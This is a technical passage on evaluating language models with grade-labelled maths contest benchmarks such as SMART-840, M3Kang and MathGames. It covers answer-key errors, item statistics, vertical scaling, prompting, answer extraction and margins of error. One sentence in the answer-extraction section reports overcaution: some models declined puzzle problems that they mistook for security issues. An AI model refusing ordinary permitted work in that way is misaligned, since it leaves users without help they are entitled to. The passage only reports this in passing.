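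All three markers agreed on 94% of the final questions, and Huti and colleagues treat this as the lowest score at which a model would be useful in a classroom. That figure leaves out the 34 questions they dropped for lack of agreement. With those included, the markers agreed on 658 of 735, or about 90%.

Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve, because a good model makes few real mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues found this when they built Apex, a set of competition problems that the best models of the time could not solve. At a late stage they had 24 problems that seemed too hard for the models, but closer checking found something wrong with half of them, leaving 12.

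The same thing can happen in a school-level set. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94.9% on Kangaroo 2025, so it missed eight or nine of the 168 problems. If three answer keys were wrong, they could account for about a third of its apparent mistakes. A model that scored 50% would have about 84 apparent mistakes, so three wrong keys would make little difference to its result.

When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong. On a difficult problem, models often choose different wrong options, as GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro did with the jigsaw. Models can also agree because one wrong option is especially tempting, so a person has to solve the problem again before changing anything. Dekoninck and colleagues review their research-level questions again after models have answered them. They rarely make changes at that point, because a correction could favour models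 that have already seen the question, and they remove a question only after confirming a serious fault. Outsiders can help to find errors in a public benchmark, but for the Visual Reasoning Benchmark they need to arrange access first, since Huti and colleagues withhold the images and the key.

### Problems shared by several ages

Torres-Camps and colleagues identified duplicates by comparing the problems' text, then removed them from the higher levels. This method can miss important differences in the pictures. The question in the 2021 jigsaw problem is nearly the same at several levels, so comparing only the wording could mistake the negative-number version for a copy of the third-grade one and delete it.

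Even when two problems are the same, deleting one copy loses information. The dataset no longer records that the setters also thought the problem suitable for older pupils, and a model's success on it counts only towards the younger group. In the resulting dataset, no problem has more than one level.

MathGames keeps every label, so the tennis-ball problem has three. M3Kang could do the same by storing each problem once with a list of all its levels. Each problem would still count only once in the overall score.

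## Checking the grade labels against pupils' results

A grade label is a prediction that pupils of a certain age can solve a problem and that younger pupils will find it harder. The most direct check is to give the same children one problem labelled for grades 3 and 4 and another labelled for grades 7 and 8. If 80% of a group of sixth-graders solve the first and only 40% solve the second, the problem with the higher grade label is harder for them. Contests almost never provide this comparison, because each child sits only the paper for their own age. Researchers have to use the results that contests do produce, starting with how each age group did on its own problems.

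### Two measures for a single item

The difficulty index is the share of pupils who answer an item correctly, so it is 0.60 if 240 of 400 pupils get the item right. With five options, even an item that nobody can solve has an index of about 0.20, because pupils guess. An index of 0.60 would result if half the pupils knew the answer and the other half guessed, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The index depends on how researchers count blank answers. If 150 of 400 pupils answer correctly, 150 answer wrongly and 100 leave the item blank, dividing by all pupils gives an index of 0.375. Cherian and colleagues divide by attempts, which would give 0.50. Torres-Camps and colleagues credit Catalan pupils with a fifth of a correct answer for each blank, as if they had guessed, which would give 0.425. Blanks are probably rare in the American contest, but the American and Catalan indices are still not quite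 the same measure.

The discrimination index measures whether strong pupils do better on an item than weak ones. Cherian and colleagues rank pupils by total score, then subtract the difficulty index among the bottom 20% from the index among the top 20%. With 400 pupils, each group has 80. If 68 of the top group and 20 of the bottom group solve the item, the discrimination index is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. If 36 and 32 solve it, the discrimination index is only 0.05, so the item hardly separates the two groups.

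A negative discrimination index means that weak pupils did better than strong ones, often because the answer key is wrong or the drawing is misprinted. Benchmark builders who have pupils' answers can therefore find suspicious items without running a model. A low value is harder to interpret, because very easy items cannot separate strong pupils from weak ones by much. If 90% of pupils solve an item, the index cannot exceed 0.50, because even if every failure is in the bottom fifth, half of that fifth still succeed.

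### Item response theory

Both indices describe an item only relative to the pupils who took it. Item response theory separates the pupil from the item. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(α(θ − d)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the pupil's ability and d is the item's difficulty, both measured in logits on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A pupil whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With α = 1, the chance is 73% for a pupil one logit above the item and 27% for a pupil one logit below.

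The number α describes how sharply the item separates pupils, much like the discrimination index. With α = 2, the same two pupils have chances of 88% and 12%, compared with 62% and 38% when α = 0.5. The Rasch model, the simplest version, gives every item the same α, so items differ only in difficulty.

A success rate p converts back to the logit scale as ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Rates of 50%, 60%, 85% and 95% become 0, 0.41, 1.73 and 2.94 logits. On this scale, a rise from 85% to 95% is about three times as large as a rise from 50% to 60%, although both are ten percentage points.

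The formula depends only on the difference θ − d, so adding 2 to every pupil's ability and every item's difficulty leaves all predicted results unchanged. This does not matter within a single paper, because all the pupils face the same items. But when two papers have different pupils and different items, the results alone cannot determine how much the papers differ in difficulty.

### Twelve grades of American results

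Pupils from two school years sat each paper in SMART-840. The table gives the average success rates from Cherian and colleagues, and the gap between the two years in percentage points and logits. The logit gaps are a rough conversion of the averages.

| Grades | Younger year | Older year | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 58.8% | 67.6% | 8.8 | 0.38 |
| 3 and 4 | 62.3% | 70.1% | 7.8 | 0.35 |
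| 5 and 6 | 59.1% | 65.4% | 6.3 | 0.27 |
| 7 and 8 | 59.7% | 64.3% | 4.6 | 0.20 |
| 9 and 10 | 64.2% | 69.3% | 5.1 | 0.23 |
| 11 and 12 | 64.9% | 65.6% | 0.7 | 0.03 |

The older year did better on all six papers. Both years answered the same items, so these gaps are real differences between the two groups of children. But they can't be used to check the labels, because all the items within each paper have the same label.

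Pupils' average scores don't show whether the papers get harder from grade to grade. Second-graders averaged 67.6% and twelfth-graders 65.6%, because the setters write each paper for its own age group. The averages would stay near 65% if ability and difficulty both rose by the same amount from one paper to the next, but also if neither rose. Most people believe that both rise, with good reason, but they base this on what they know about children and schools.

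The table measures six of the eleven steps from grade 1 to grade 12, and these add up to about 1.5 logits. The other five, such as the step from grade 2 to grade 3, are between grades that sat different test papers. If each of these equals the average of the steps on either side, together they add about 1.2 logits, which puts twelfth-graders about 2.7 logits above first-graders.

The average difficulty, estimated from these abilities and each paper's results, rises by about 2.4 logits from the first paper to the last. More than half of that rise occurs by the paper for grades 5 and 6. Ignoring guessing, a child with a 50% chance of solving a typical item in the first paper would have about an 8% chance on a typical item in the last.

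This estimate supports the order of the labels, but it depends mostly on the assumption. If keener children start to enter the contest in grade 3, the true step from grade 2 is larger than the estimate. If the keenest leave for other contests in grade 9, the true step there is smaller than the estimate and could even be negative. SMART-840 has no data that would show whether either happens.

Papers for older pupils have fewer pictures, and the pupils' results also help show whether this affects difficulty. Cherian and colleagues report pupils' success separately for items with and without a picture, and the two rates differ by at most four percentage points on every paper. In grades 9 and 10, for example, the rates were 71.2% with a picture and 67.2% without. The falling share of pictures therefore hardly changes how hard a paper is for children. In Catalonia, Torres-Camps and colleagues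 found that pupils did better on the items with figures.

The American breakdown labels its figures by pairs of grades ("grades 1 and 2", "3 and 4" and so on), but they describe only the older year in each pair. Weighting the picture and text-only figures by their shares of the items gives 67.6%, 70.1%, 65.4%, 64.3%, 69.3% and 65.6%, which are the older years' averages. Comparing a model with this breakdown therefore means comparing it with the stronger of the two years.

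### Joining papers through shared problems

Comparing test papers from different school years requires a vertical scale, a single scale of ability and difficulty that covers several years. *Module 31 Scaling I Overview of Procedures* (2010), a teaching text from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, describes vertical scaling as the process that makes scores comparable across grades. Interest in it grew after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, when American states wanted to track pupils' growth. Briggs, in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, explains that it is needed because third-graders and fourth-graders take tests that differ in content and difficulty.

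The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) lists several ways to collect the data. The same pupils can take both tests, as in the sixth-grade example above, or researchers can randomly split one population and give each half a different test. In a third design, which suits schools better, two different populations each take their own test and also answer a set of common items that links the two tests.

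One common item shows how the link works. Suppose that 40% of one year solve it and 60% of a later year do. The log-odds are −0.41 and +0.41, so the later year is 0.81 logits ahead. The item is the same for both, so its difficulty cancels out. (The calculation treats each year as if all its pupils had the same ability. Allowing for the spread within a year makes the gap somewhat larger.)

With five answer options, pupils can also get a question right by guessing. If those who don't know the answer guess at random, success rates of 40% and 60% mean that about 25% and 50% of pupils know it. The gap between the two years is then 1.10 logits instead of 0.81, so a Kangaroo scale that ignored guessing would understate the gap.

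The International Mathematical Games have the right structure for a vertical scale. In the 2017 Italian final, for example, ages 11 to 13 and ages 15 to 18 shared problems 3 to 10. If, hypothetically, the younger group averaged 40% on those eight problems and the older group 60%, setting the younger group's ability at 0 would put the older group's at 0.81.

If 35% of the older group solved problem 14, which the younger group never saw, the log-odds are −0.62. The problem is therefore 0.62 logits above the older group, at 0.81 + 0.62 = 1.43, and the model predicts that about 19% of the younger group would have solved it. This lets us compare the difficulty of a 17-year-old's problem with that of a 12-year-old's. The older groups' problem sets overlap in the same way, so the linking could extend to the whole sheet.

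Nobody can build a vertical scale from the public results, because the official data that Cocchieri and colleagues collected for the 2024 national final give only the number of problems each participant solved. A fourteen-year-old who solved 8 of 12 problems must have solved six, seven or eight of the ten that the younger group also had, but the total does not show how many. The organisers could make a vertical scale possible by publishing results for each problem. The order of the problems would still be a minor complication, because problem 5 is fifth on the youngest group's list and first for ages 18 to 20, so the youngest group may reach it with less time left.

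M3Kang has the opposite gap. Its Catalan data cover individual problems, with over 68,000 entrants, or about 8,500 per level on average. That is enough to estimate a problem's difficulty index to within about one percentage point. But after duplicates were removed, each of the 114 problems belongs to only one level. Where the 2024 papers shared problems, older pupils' results on the removed copies would have linked the levels.

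Torres-Camps and colleagues say the levels reflect difficulty for humans, but their pupil data can only show which of the fourteen or so problems within a level were hard for pupils of that age, not whether level 5 is harder than level 2.

### What a link depends on

The choice of common items can greatly change the results of a vertical scale. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* used maths data for grades 3 to 7 from i-Ready Diagnostic, a commercial American test. The differences between grades looked much larger when the common items came from the upper grade than when they came from the lower grade, and a mixture gave results in between.

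An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose schools teach division of fractions in grade 6, and 20% of fifth-graders and 70% of sixth-graders can do it, a gap of 2.2 logits. On an item about adding fractions, which both years have learned, the figures might be 60% and 70%, a gap of 0.4 logits. The children are the same in both comparisons, so the larger gap on the first item mostly reflects whether they have had the lesson.

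Pupils' results can also make curriculum order look like difficulty. A ten-year-old who has never seen the notation cannot answer "What is log₁₀ 1000?", but a seventeen-year-old who has seen it needs only a few seconds. Pupils' results would therefore place the question high on a vertical scale, which would be correct for pupils. But the notation appears in a language model's training data, so the model only has to count zeros. Even a validated label from MM-MATH or CMMaTH would thus reflect both when schools teach a topic and how much thought the problem takes. This affects contest problems less because they require little taught knowledge.

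Contest problems have a different weakness because it is unclear what the scale would measure. Briggs and Peck (2015) argue that a vertical scale needs a coherent idea of what grows from grade to grade, and propose basing the scale on the steps by which children learn a topic. A Kangaroo paper mixes geometry, number work, algebra and logic puzzles. Children may improve quickly at one and slowly at another, and a single scale would average the two.

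The same item can also work differently at different ages. *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)* (2023) reports results from a 25-item test of computational thinking, the step-by-step reasoning behind programming, given to pupils in grades 3 to 6. Three statistical checks compared pupils of similar overall ability in grades 3–4 and grades 5–6, looking for items on which their chances of success still differed. Every item differed on at least two checks, and 16 differed on all three. These were puzzle-like tasks for young children, so linking Kangaroo papers with only one or two problems could be unreliable.

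Statistical choices also affect how much pupils appear to grow. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* describes eight vertical scales built from the same reading results of Colorado pupils, using different models, linking methods and ways of estimating ability. Some choices stretched the scale and others compressed it, but growth slowed in the higher grades on all eight scales. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012), which compares the scales of 16 American states, also describes slowing growth as a common pattern in earlier research.

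The shrinking gaps between paired years in SMART-840 fit that pattern. If it holds for the whole contest, a difference of one Kangaroo level should represent a larger gap in primary school than in high school, and a chart that spaces the levels evenly will be misleading.

Building the links need not be expensive. In *Numeracy across grades*, Ræder, Andersson and Olsen (2022) connected Norway's national numeracy tests for grades 5 and 8 by giving a linking test, made up of existing items, to samples of pupils in the grades between. A Kangaroo organiser could similarly give some fifth-graders ten problems from the paper for grades 3 and 4. Five such links would join all six papers. With 200 pupils in each year, the success rates on a single problem would be accurate to about ±7 percentage points, and averaging over ten problems would reduce the error further.

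### Who entered the contest

Because entry to contests is voluntary, the pupils in these data are probably better at maths than their classmates, or at least keener. This makes the items look easier than they would be for a whole year group. If the selection were equally strong at every age, it would shift the whole scale without changing the order of the papers.

Selection probably differs between grades in the American data, where entries are highest in grades 1 to 8 and fall below 1,000 for each grade from 9 to 12 over the five years. Cherian and colleagues suggest that older pupils have other contests to choose from. If only enthusiasts still enter the Kangaroo at 17, their 65% implies a harder paper than the same score from a broad group of eight-year-olds, but it implies an easier one if the best pupils have left for more demanding contests. The near-zero gap between grades 11 and 12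 might also be due to who enters, rather than to pupils learning little in their last year.

Small samples also make the item statistics noisy. Pupils in each year of the contest saw only that year's items, so fewer than 1,000 entrants over five years means fewer than about 200 per item in a grade. A difficulty index near 0.5 then has a margin of error of at least ±7 points. For the discrimination index, the top and bottom fifths have about 40 pupils each, and the margin is roughly ±20 points. An upper-grade item with a discrimination index of 0.10 could easily have a true value of 0.30 or −0.10. *Effects of Vertical Scaling Methods on Linear Growth Estimation* notes that most studies of vertical scaling assume long tests and large samples, and that little is known about how the methods perform without them. The contest papers, with 24 or 30 items and a few hundred entrants, are among these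 little-studied cases.

Selection is even stronger in the International Mathematical Games. The 2024 results come from a national final, so most entrants had already passed earlier rounds. The top category, with 25 participants, is for adults who finished in the top three in an earlier national final. Its scores come from some of the best puzzle-solvers in Italy, so they are a poor guide to how hard the problems are for adults in general.

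### Which labels have pupil evidence behind them

The table compares what each benchmark has within a grade, where pupil results can rank the items, with what it has across grades.

| Benchmark | Source of the grade label | Pupil evidence within a grade | Pupil evidence across grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-840 | Contest committee | Success rates for all 840 items | Only between two years that share a paper |
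| M3Kang | Contest committee | Success rates for 114 of 1,747 items | None |
| MathGames | Contest organisers | Total scores only | Shared problems, but no results for each problem |
| MM-MATH | School curriculum | Success rates, used for easy, medium and hard labels | None |
| CMMaTH | Question bank | None | None |
| STEM, maths part | Grade of the practised skill | None | None |
| Visual Reasoning Benchmark | Year of the exam | None, three adults solved the items | Covers one stage of schooling |

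None of these benchmarks has tested with pupils whether items labelled for higher grades are harder across the whole range of grades. SMART-840 has the best evidence, which supports strong claims about which items second-graders found hard, but only weaker claims about whether second-grade items are easier than tenth-grade items. In MM-MATH, it is unknown whether a "hard" grade 7 item is harder than an "easy" grade 9 item.

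Expert judgement has some value where pupil data are missing. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's test of a representative sample of pupils, publishes items with expert difficulty labels and national success rates. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 631 multiple-choice maths items from NAEP for grades 4, 8 and 12. In all three grades, pupils did better on the items labelled easy than on those labelled hard. This is good evidence for difficulty labels within a grade when professional test developers assign them. It is weaker evidence for the grade a website gives an exercise, and it again leaves open how difficulty compares between grades.

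### Asking language models how hard an item is

Trials with pupils are slow and expensive, so several recent studies have tested whether language models can estimate item difficulty instead. Benchmark builders could use these estimates to label thousands of items.

Models are poor at estimating the difficulty of NAEP items when asked directly. Acquaye and colleagues had models estimate what percentage of pupils in a grade would solve each item, and the estimates had almost no correlation with the real percentages (between −0.14 and 0.14). GPT-4o did about as badly.

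The researchers had more success when they used the models to simulate pupils. For each item, a model answered as 300 pupils of a given grade, of whom 75 were below basic level, 105 basic, 75 proficient and 45 advanced. The researchers used the share of correct answers as a simulated difficulty index and also fitted a Rasch model to the answers. When they combined three models from Google's Gemma family, the correlation with real pupils' success was 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

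Models that were better at maths were worse at simulating pupils. Llama-3.3-70B solved 92% of the items but simulated a class poorly, while Gemma-2-9B solved 72% and was among the better simulators. A model that solves an item easily apparently has trouble making the mistakes a struggling child would make. The simulated pupils also chose the wrong option most popular with real pupils on only 31% to 47% of items, compared with 25% expected by chance with four options. They predicted how many pupils would answer wrongly much better than which wrong option those pupils would choose.

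Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared difficulty estimates from more than 20 models with difficulty measured in trials with real test-takers. On 1,385 maths questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, the average rank correlation between the models' estimates and the official easy, medium and hard labels was 0.41. GPT-5 reached 0.25 and GPT-4o 0.55, so newer models were not reliably better. The models agreed with one another more than with the test-takers, and their estimates clustered towards the easy end.

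GPT-4o thus estimated difficulty fairly well on the SAT but hardly better than chance on NAEP. Li, Chen and colleagues gave the models the correct answer and asked for only three levels of difficulty, and SAT items may also vary more in ways that are visible in the text. Neither study tested the same prompt on both sets, so the reason for the gap is unclear, and a good result on one exam does not guarantee one on another.

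The tendency to call items easy also appears outside maths. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) used a large reading and writing test. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached an agreement of 0.578 with the measured levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All the language models had trouble recognising the hard items, and the much newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. For maths questions, *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) instead uses a language model to extract features such as the number of solution steps and likely misconceptions, then predicts how pupils would respond, drawing on a dataset of over 250,000 real answers.

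For graded visual benchmarks, these methods have two gaps. Seven of the ten models that Acquaye and colleagues used cannot read images, so the results are weak evidence about problems that depend on a picture. They also computed each correlation within one grade, which tests whether simulated fourth-graders find the right fourth-grade items hard, but not how difficulty compares across grades. A researcher could give the same item to simulated fourth-graders and simulated eighth-graders and treat it as a common item, but would need real pupils' answers from both grades to check the size of the gap between the two simulated classes.

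## Running the models and scoring the answers

Once the problems and labels are ready, researchers have to decide what to write in the prompt, how long a model may reason, which tools it gets, how many times to ask each question, and how to extract the answer from its reply. These choices can change a score by more than the differences between school grades that the benchmark is meant to measure.

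### The prompt

Cherian and colleagues gave the models each SMART-840 problem as text with its picture. They told the models to explain the intermediate steps and to end with one of the options, which they relabelled A1, B2, C3, D4 and E5. A search for "A1" in a reply will not match the word "a".

They then repeated the test and told the models to answer without any explanation. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 49.5% to 17.6% on number problems and from 63.4% to 31.5% on algebra. SMART-840 has about 227 number problems, so guessing would usually score between 15% and 25%, and GPT-4o did no better than that. Claude-3's accuracy dropped in a similar way and Gemini-Pro's somewhat less. Each piece of a model's reply depends on the text before it, so a model can use written steps as scratch paper, but not if it has to name an option at once. These results are from 2024, and many newer models reason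 at length before they write the visible reply, so the same instruction should lower their accuracy much less.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can still affect scores. When Dekoninck and colleagues first tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash for MathArena, it scored well below Google's own figures, failing some fairly easy problems while doing well on harder ones. The phrase "think step by step" had made the model stop reasoning too early, and its scores rose once they deleted it. On a test arranged by school grade, a fault like this could be mistaken for a weakness on problems for young children. The Kangaroo 2025 prompt contains a similar phrase, "Reason step by step", which may or may not have had the same effect.

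A prompt can also suit some models better than others. Cherian and colleagues chose wording that worked well for the commercial models, but the open models often failed to follow it. For MathGames, Cocchieri and colleagues used the prompt recommended by each model's developer, or searched for the most effective one if there was no recommendation. This is fairer to each model, but it means that both the prompts and the effort spent finding them differ between models.

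### Reasoning, tools and limits

Some models have a "thinking" mode, often with a setting for how much effort to spend, and researchers can also let a model run code. Cocchieri and colleagues tested the effect of running code and of taking the most common of several answers, using the text-only problems in MathGames. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained for maths, scored 33.9% with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of eight answers gave 34.6%, and letting it run Python with one answer per problem gave 40.2%. With both, it scored 45.4%, just above the 44.6% that GPT-4o scored with one attempt per problem and no Python.

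Tools can also change how accuracy varies with age. NuminaMath-7B, another small maths model, scored 28.8% on text problems for ages 8 to 10 and 22.4% on those for adults over 25. With Python, its score rose to 39.2% on the youngest group's problems and fell to 18.0% on the adults', widening the gap from about 6 points to 21. The youngest group has only 107 text problems, so its gain amounts to 11 more correct answers.

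Limits on time and length lower scores most on problems that need long reasoning. MathArena at first allowed 20 tool calls per problem on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Raising the limit to 200 increased the score of the open model DeepSeek-v3.2 from 25% to 50%. Although the limit was the same for every model, the test had partly measured which models could finish within 20 calls. On a set of hard problems, Claude Opus 4.6 kept reaching its limit of 128,000 tokens (the units of text a model writes) until Dekoninck and colleagues switched on a setting that the model's documentation called outdated.

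Other faults came from the services that connect researchers to the models. One server cut off requests to the GLM models after several idle minutes, so the models gave no answer to harder problems. Early hosting services for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models ignored the effort setting and always ran them at medium effort.

Dekoninck and colleagues found several of these faults because they could not reproduce the developers' published scores. This check needs a published score on the same test, and it is better at catching scores that are too low than scores that are too high. They also resend failed requests until they get a reply, but drop a model that fails too often, because many retries can raise or lower its score. One likely reason is that if long replies fail most, the model is scored mostly on short ones.

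### Asking more than once

Most models choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same problem can get different answers on different runs. Cherian and colleagues ran GPT-4o about five times on SMART-840. Its accuracy averaged 41.6% on the problems for grades 1 and 2, with a standard deviation between runs of 7.1 percentage points. The standard deviation was only 0.8 points on the problems for grades 5 to 8. Gemini-Flash, which they ran twice, had a standard deviation of 13.7 points on the problems for grades 9 and 10.

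Some of these figures are too large to come from random word choice alone. If a model's answers to different problems vary independently, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed √(0.25/n) for n problems, which is the value when the model has a 50% chance of answering each problem correctly. That limit is 4.6 points for the 120 problems for grades 1 and 2, and 4.1 points for the 150 for grades 9 and 10. With only five runs, GPT-4o's 7.1 might still be due to chance. Gemini-Flash's 13.7 is more than three times the limit, so something else probably changed between its two runs, such as the number of failed requests or unreadable replies. An average over the runs would hide such a fault, so it is useful to publish each run's score.

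Torres-Camps and colleagues average three runs for M3Kang. In most cases, Cocchieri and colleagues have the model always choose the most likely next piece of text. This gives nearly the same answer on each run, but it doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different one.

### Finding the answer in the reply

In SMART-840, a program searches each reply for one of the five answer labels. It marks the problem wrong if it finds no label, if the reply names several options, or if the model declines to answer. Some models declined because they mistook the puzzle picture for a security problem. In one problem for grades 3 and 4, the task is to find which of five keys cannot be cut into three different figures of five squares. The small open model XGen-MM answered that all five could be cut and that no option was correct, so it received no credit for the problem.

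To check the scoring program, Cherian and colleagues read all of GPT-4o's replies themselves and also marked a reply wrong if its working was unreasonable. GPT-4o's average rose from 42.4% to 42.5%, and no grade band changed by more than 2 points. Automatic scoring was therefore good enough for GPT-4o, but this is weak evidence about models that often don't follow the answer format.

The M3Kang prompt tells the model to put its reasoning after "Reasoning:" and an option from A) to E) after "Answer:". The program records the last option it finds anywhere in the reply as the model's answer. If a model writes "Answer: B)" and then explains why C) is wrong, the program would record C.

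MoonDream and Google's small Gemma models scored below chance (20%) on M3Kang because they ignored the answer format. MoonDream scored 8.9%, and the Gemma models scored between 15.3% and 18.8% in English. A model would score 8.9% if it guessed on 44.5% of the problems and gave no readable answer to the rest (0.2 × 0.445 = 0.089). The true split may be different, but a score this low reflects a failure to follow instructions more than weak maths. Benchmark builders should report the share of unreadable answers separately. M3Kang's scoring also favours the children, because pupils get a fifth of the credit for a correct answer when they leave a problem blank, and models get none.

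If MathArena's program cannot read an answer, it sends the model a follow-up message telling it to restate the answer in the right format without more reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues added this step because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its final answer in the required box, however detailed the prompt was. In the Kangaroo set, they also have to tell models to box the letter of the option and not its value, since many options are numbers.

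Even a program that scores every final answer correctly will give credit for some bad reasoning. In a 2020 problem for grades 1 and 2, a kangaroo goes up 3 steps of a staircase each time a rabbit goes down 2, and the child has to find the step where they meet. Gemini-Pro got the correct answer, 6, by taking the lowest common multiple of 3 and 2, which has nothing to do with the question. Only grading the solution steps, which is part of diagnosing errors, would catch this.

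### Language models as graders

Open answers are harder to match than multiple-choice letters because the same answer can be written as "1/2", "0.5" or "one half". Cocchieri and colleagues combine a program with GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o is also one of the models they test, so it judges its own answers. The risk of bias is small when the judge only compares two final answers, but using a different judge would remove it.

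MathArena originally marked answers with a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and used a language model as a second marker. People reviewed every answer on which the two disagreed, fewer than 1% of the total. Since August 2026, a language model has done the marking. It gets the problem, the correct answer and the reply, and is told not to solve the problem itself. Dekoninck and colleagues tested it on all their earlier sets of questions from research papers, and it agreed with the established mark on 99.65% of replies. At that rate, it would make fewer than one mistake on average on the 168 Kangaroo problems.

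High overall agreement can hide a problem with one model. In BrokenArXiv, another MathArena test, models are given false statements to prove, and a judge classifies each response. The judge agreed with a person on 95 of 100 replies, and three of the five disagreements were the person's mistakes. Three other judges agreed with the original on at least 96.9% of replies. Changing the judge moved most models' scores by at most 2.3 points, but Muse Spark Open gained between 5.0 and 7.5 points because some of its replies were ambiguous or incomplete.

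It also helps to count correct answers marked wrong separately from wrong answers marked correct. If a model solves only 10% of the problems, a judge that marks every answer wrong is still right 90% of the time.

### Correcting for guessing

Cocchieri and colleagues chose open answers because options let a model eliminate choices without solving the problem. Where a test does offer options, the standard correction for guessing assumes that a solver either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. If k is the share of problems it knows and c is the chance level, then

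score = k + (1 − k) × c, which gives k = (score − c)/(1 − c).

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.4% on M3Kang in English, which has five options per problem. Correcting for guessing gives (0.764 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.705. On the Visual Reasoning Benchmark, which has four options, Huti and colleagues measured 78% for Gemini 3 Flash, which becomes (0.78 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.707. Both corrected scores are about 71%, so the difference between the raw scores comes from the higher chance of guessing correctly with four options. The two tests contain different problems, so similar corrected scores do not show that the models are equally able.

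The assumption behind the correction is often wrong. A solver who reads the symbols in the jigsaw problem but ignores the shapes guesses among three options, not five, so the correction removes too little. Tempting wrong options can also make a solver do worse than chance, and the corrected score can then be negative, as MoonDream's would be at −14%.

The correction for guessing cannot reverse a trend across grades in Kangaroo data, because the questions at every grade have five answer options. It multiplies all differences between grades, and their margins of error, by 1/0.8, or 1.25.

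Weighting problems by their contest points slightly changes how scores vary with grade. GPT-4o's unweighted accuracy on SMART-840 rose by 8.4 percentage points from the lowest grade band to the highest, but its share of the available contest points rose by only 5.6 percentage points. In the highest band, it did relatively better on problems worth fewer points.

### How precise a grade's score is

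A model that solves 21 of 28 problems has an accuracy of 75%. Another 28 problems of the same kind would probably give a different figure, and the usual formula for a 95% interval shows how different:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/28) = 0.75 ± 0.16.

The model's accuracy on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 91%. Two grades have different problems, so the margin of error for the difference in accuracy between them is larger, by a factor of √2 if both have the same accuracy and number of problems. The table gives these margins for the grade group sizes in three Kangaroo benchmarks, assuming 75% accuracy.

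| Problems | Number in a grade group | Margin for one group | Margin for the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3Kang, only those with pupils' results | about 14 | ±23 points | ±32 points |
| Kangaroo 2025 | 28 on average | ±16 points | ±23 points |
| SMART-840, grades 1–4 | 120 | ±8 points | ±11 points |
| SMART-840, grades 5–12 | 150 | ±7 points | ±10 points |
| M3Kang, all | about 218 | ±6 points | ±8 points |

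If a model were equally good at all six grade levels of a single year's contest, its best and worst scores would still differ by about 20 points on average, so many differences between grades in one year's results are noise. Testing more models doesn't remove this noise, because they all answer the same problems. If the test for grades 5 and 6 contains three unusually awkward drawings, every model may score lower at that level.

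Pooling several years of papers narrows the margin of error. Five years with 28 problems each give 140 problems and a margin of about ±7 points. A margin of ±5 would take about 290 problems per grade group, or ten years of papers. Researchers can also merge neighbouring grades, but this hides any differences between them.

Repeated runs narrow the margin of error only up to a point, because they test the model on the same problems. Suppose a model always solves 14 of the 28 problems and solves each of the others half the time, averaging 75% again. One run has a margin of ±16 points, four runs have ±11, and even an unlimited number would have ±9. Dekoninck and colleagues use the formula above with n as the number of attempts, which treats four attempts at one problem like attempts at four problems. For this model the formula would give ±8, which is too narrow. M3Kang's printed margin of ±0.9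 for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also narrow, since 1,747 problems at 76.4% accuracy give a 95% margin of ±2.0 even before any split by grade.

The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. For the Visual Reasoning Benchmark, Huti and colleagues draw a random sample from the questions, putting each one back after drawing it. They compute the accuracy on this sample, repeat the process 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For a simple accuracy score, this gives almost the same interval as the formula, about ±3 points for 78% on 701 questions. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities with no simple interval formula, such as the rise in accuracy from the lowest grade to the highest. It also handles repeated runs correctly if each problem is drawn together with all its runs.

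Both methods give poor intervals near a perfect score. A model that solves all 28 problems gets a bootstrap interval of zero width, because every resample is also perfect. The formula can give an upper limit above 100%, and one of MathArena's published intervals runs from 91.7% to 101.3%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids both problems. For 27 correct answers out of 28, it runs from 82% to 99%.

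## Reading accuracy by grade

An accuracy-by-grade chart plots a model's score on each grade's problems, from the lowest grade to the highest. A solver who learned maths in school order should score lower at higher grades. On contest papers, models' accuracy often rises with grade instead, by an amount that depends on the dataset, the model and the mix of problems at each grade.

### SMART-840 and the models of 2024

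The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the six commercial models that Cherian and colleagues ran on SMART-840. Each figure is an average of at least two runs.

| Model | Grades 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 | 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.6 | 38.6 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4v | 39.2 | 38.3 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 43.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 25.8 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 30.7 | 39.3 | 41.3 |
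| Gemini-Flash | 19.2 | 29.2 | 22.0 | 30.7 | 38.7 | 36.7 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 38.3 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 40.7 | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude-3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 47.9 | 38.6 | 44.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

Five of the six models did better on the test papers for grades 11 and 12 than on those for grades 1 and 2. The researchers concluded that models were getting better at problems for older pupils but lacked the foundations for problems written for young children.

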